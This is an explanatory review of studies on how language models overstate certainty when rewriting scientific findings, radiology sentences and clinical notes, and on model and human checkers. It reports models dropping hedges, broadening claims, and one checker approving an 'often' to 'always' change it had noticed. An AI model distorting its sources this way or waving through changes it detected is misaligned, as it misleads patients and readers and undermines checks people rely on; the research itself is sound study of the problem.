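Nobody has a reliable absolute scale for the certainty of a sentence, so another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the two texts directly. It received them as "Text A" and "Text B", reasoned about their wording, and chose one of five options ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

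These are the percentages of rewrites with changed certainty:

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, news style | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
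| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both roughly equally often. On the radiology sentences, every model except Llama raised certainty more often, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Models preserved hedges less well in news style, partly because of its stock phrases. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini's and Qwen3's began "Researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

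Rewrites might tend towards certainty simply because a heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Four of the five models made 50 to 75% of the least certain findings more certain, but the models made only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones less certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already stated confidently.

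The 2024 ChatGPT headlines described earlier suggested that a model hedges less when it has learned that a claim is true. Belem and colleagues tested this idea on the scientific findings by asking models to judge the truth of each claim. The answers barely correlated with the direction of the distortion (about −0.1).

### Repeated paraphrasing

People often pass on text that someone else has already reworded. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

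Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first pass, while upward shifts in certainty kept accumulating in radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty stayed nearly flat for every model. In one series of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present".

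The share of sentences that were stronger than the original rose from 20% after the first pass to 40% after five. If every pass had strengthened 20% of the sentences that were still intact, the share would have reached 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The last four passes each strengthened only about 7% of the remaining sentences on average, so some hedges evidently survive rewording much better than others.

The radiology sentences came from reports with about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so later passes had more left to remove. Belem and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference between the two kinds of text, but they did not test it.

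### Prompts, decoding and larger models

The researchers added three instructions to the prompts for the scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together these reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the bias toward greater certainty. About 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty of their source, but they raised and lowered it about equally often.

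Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word, increased distortion by 9 to 20%, mostly toward greater certainty. The problem therefore doesn't come from randomness in the output.

Larger models preserved certainty somewhat better in some model families. When rewriting in news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano, but it raised certainty in only 15.1% of cases, so it must have lowered certainty about twice as often. GPT-5.4 therefore did not show the general tendency to raise certainty, at least on this task.

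### How much the judge can detect

All of these figures depend on GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts. To check them, 129 people compared 240 of the text pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual rater. The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one person, but people often disagree about which of two texts is more certain.

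On 100 pairs that the researchers had constructed to be equally certain, an early version of the judge found a consistent difference in 13, rating the rewrite more certain in 9 and less certain in 4. If the final version has a similar error rate, judge error could explain all of the 12.5% for GPT-5.4 nano's simplified radiology sentences, but not all of the 75% for news style.

Most of the shifts are small, however. When Belem and colleagues counted only verdicts of "clearly" more or less certain, distortion in news style fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, but four of the five models still leaned toward greater certainty. I would therefore put more weight on the direction of the shifts than on the headline percentages.

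Length explains part of the effect. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, since dropping "may" or "the evidence suggests" is an easy way to shorten a sentence. But when the researchers kept only rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of their news versions.

### Clinical notes

In a second study from June 2026, *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 phrases in 1,200 whole clinical documents. Each phrase consisted of a medical target, such as "pneumonia", and a cue, such as "possible". They sorted the cues into five levels, from definite absence to conditions that a doctor merely wants to check for. GPT-OSS 120B (a reasoning model), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

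With a plain prompt, the models kept 33 to 55% of the targets. Of those, 34 to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38 to 45% became definite statements. The models rarely added hedging (about 2%). A prompt that told them to preserve uncertain statements helped, but the best result was 62.5%.

These numbers look far worse than those of Belem and colleagues, who also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on whole radiology reports and found changed certainty in 3.4% of sentences. Much of the gap arises because most sentences in a radiology report have no hedge to lose, whereas Du and colleagues scored only phrases with a cue. About 35% of Du and colleagues' phrases are flat denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so their scores mix lost hedges with lost negations. If the scoring checks the rewritten text for the same list of cues, it will also miss plain-English hedges such as "we can't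 tell yet", which a good letter to a patient might contain.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the models fail to keep hedges. Given the definitions of the five levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned 78.4% of 500 phrases to the right level. It had the most trouble with "possible", but confusing "possible" with "probable" wouldn't explain why a model writes "pneumonia" without either word.

Spoken hedges may be even easier to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing transcripts of Japanese medical videos removed conversational hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones.

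### Human science reporting

Journalists and press officers also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that human coverage inflates around 30% of them. One of the studies behind this figure, *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024), had people rate the certainty of about 800 findings and, separately, of the matching sentence in a news story or tweet. Certainty differed in 60% of the pairs. The news story or tweet was more certain in 33%, so it must have been less certain in about 27%. Most of the models leaned much more strongly towards greater certainty.

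That 60% is not comparable with the models' 75%. Both studies drew on the same collection of findings, yet GPT-5.4 mini found changed certainty in only 23.9% of the human-written news versions. Raters who see one text at a time and often disagree will sometimes give two equally certain sentences different scores, which inflates the 60%.

With the same judge, the figure is 23.9% for people and 44 to 75% for the models. This suggests that models do worse, but the comparison isn't fair. The human sentences were chosen because earlier raters had found that they closely matched the original finding, while the models' rewrites weren't filtered this way.

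Human writers also pass on exaggerations from their sources. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites a 2014 study of health news by Petroc Sumner and colleagues. When a university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not.

A more direct comparison between models and people concerns the breadth of claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models released between 2023 and early 2025, at least eight of which had no reasoning mode. They looked for three changes:

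- from a claim about the people studied to one about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective")
- from the past tense to the present
- from a description to a recommendation

A summary can make any of these changes and still keep its hedges. For example, "The drug may help teenagers" sounds cautious but makes a broader claim than "the drug helped the teenagers in the trial".

For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. Claude models were not part of this comparison, but their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals either.

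Two of the results conflict with those of Belem and colleagues. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim, and setting the temperature to 0 (effectively greedy decoding) cut those odds by 76%. The models, tasks and measures all differed, so each study could be right about its own case. For now, no decoding setting can be recommended for keeping claims as they were.

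### Checking a rewrite

If models can't be relied on to keep hedges, another model could check each rewrite against its source. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested four models as checkers on 80 passages, each with one planted change, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". The checkers had to determine whether the altered passage meant the same as the original. At first, the rest of the passage was identical to the original. Then the checkers were given a version in which Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models, had reworded everything except the altered sentence.

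| Checker | Wrongly approved, rest unchanged | Wrongly approved, rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Every checker approved more alterations when the rest of the passage was also reworded, even though the altered sentence was the same. DeepSeek sometimes identified a change and approved it anyway, describing one as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist, which directed the checkers to qualifications, frequency, scope and similar features, nearly solved the problem for three of the four. But Kaliutau included no fully reworded passages that kept the original meaning, so the checklist may also lead checkers to reject good paraphrases.

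Human readers may not be a reliable safeguard either, especially when they see only the rewrite. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. The reasoning often contained a planted error. Compared with the neutral tone, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39%, but did not significantly affect how much readers agreed with the model or said they trusted it.
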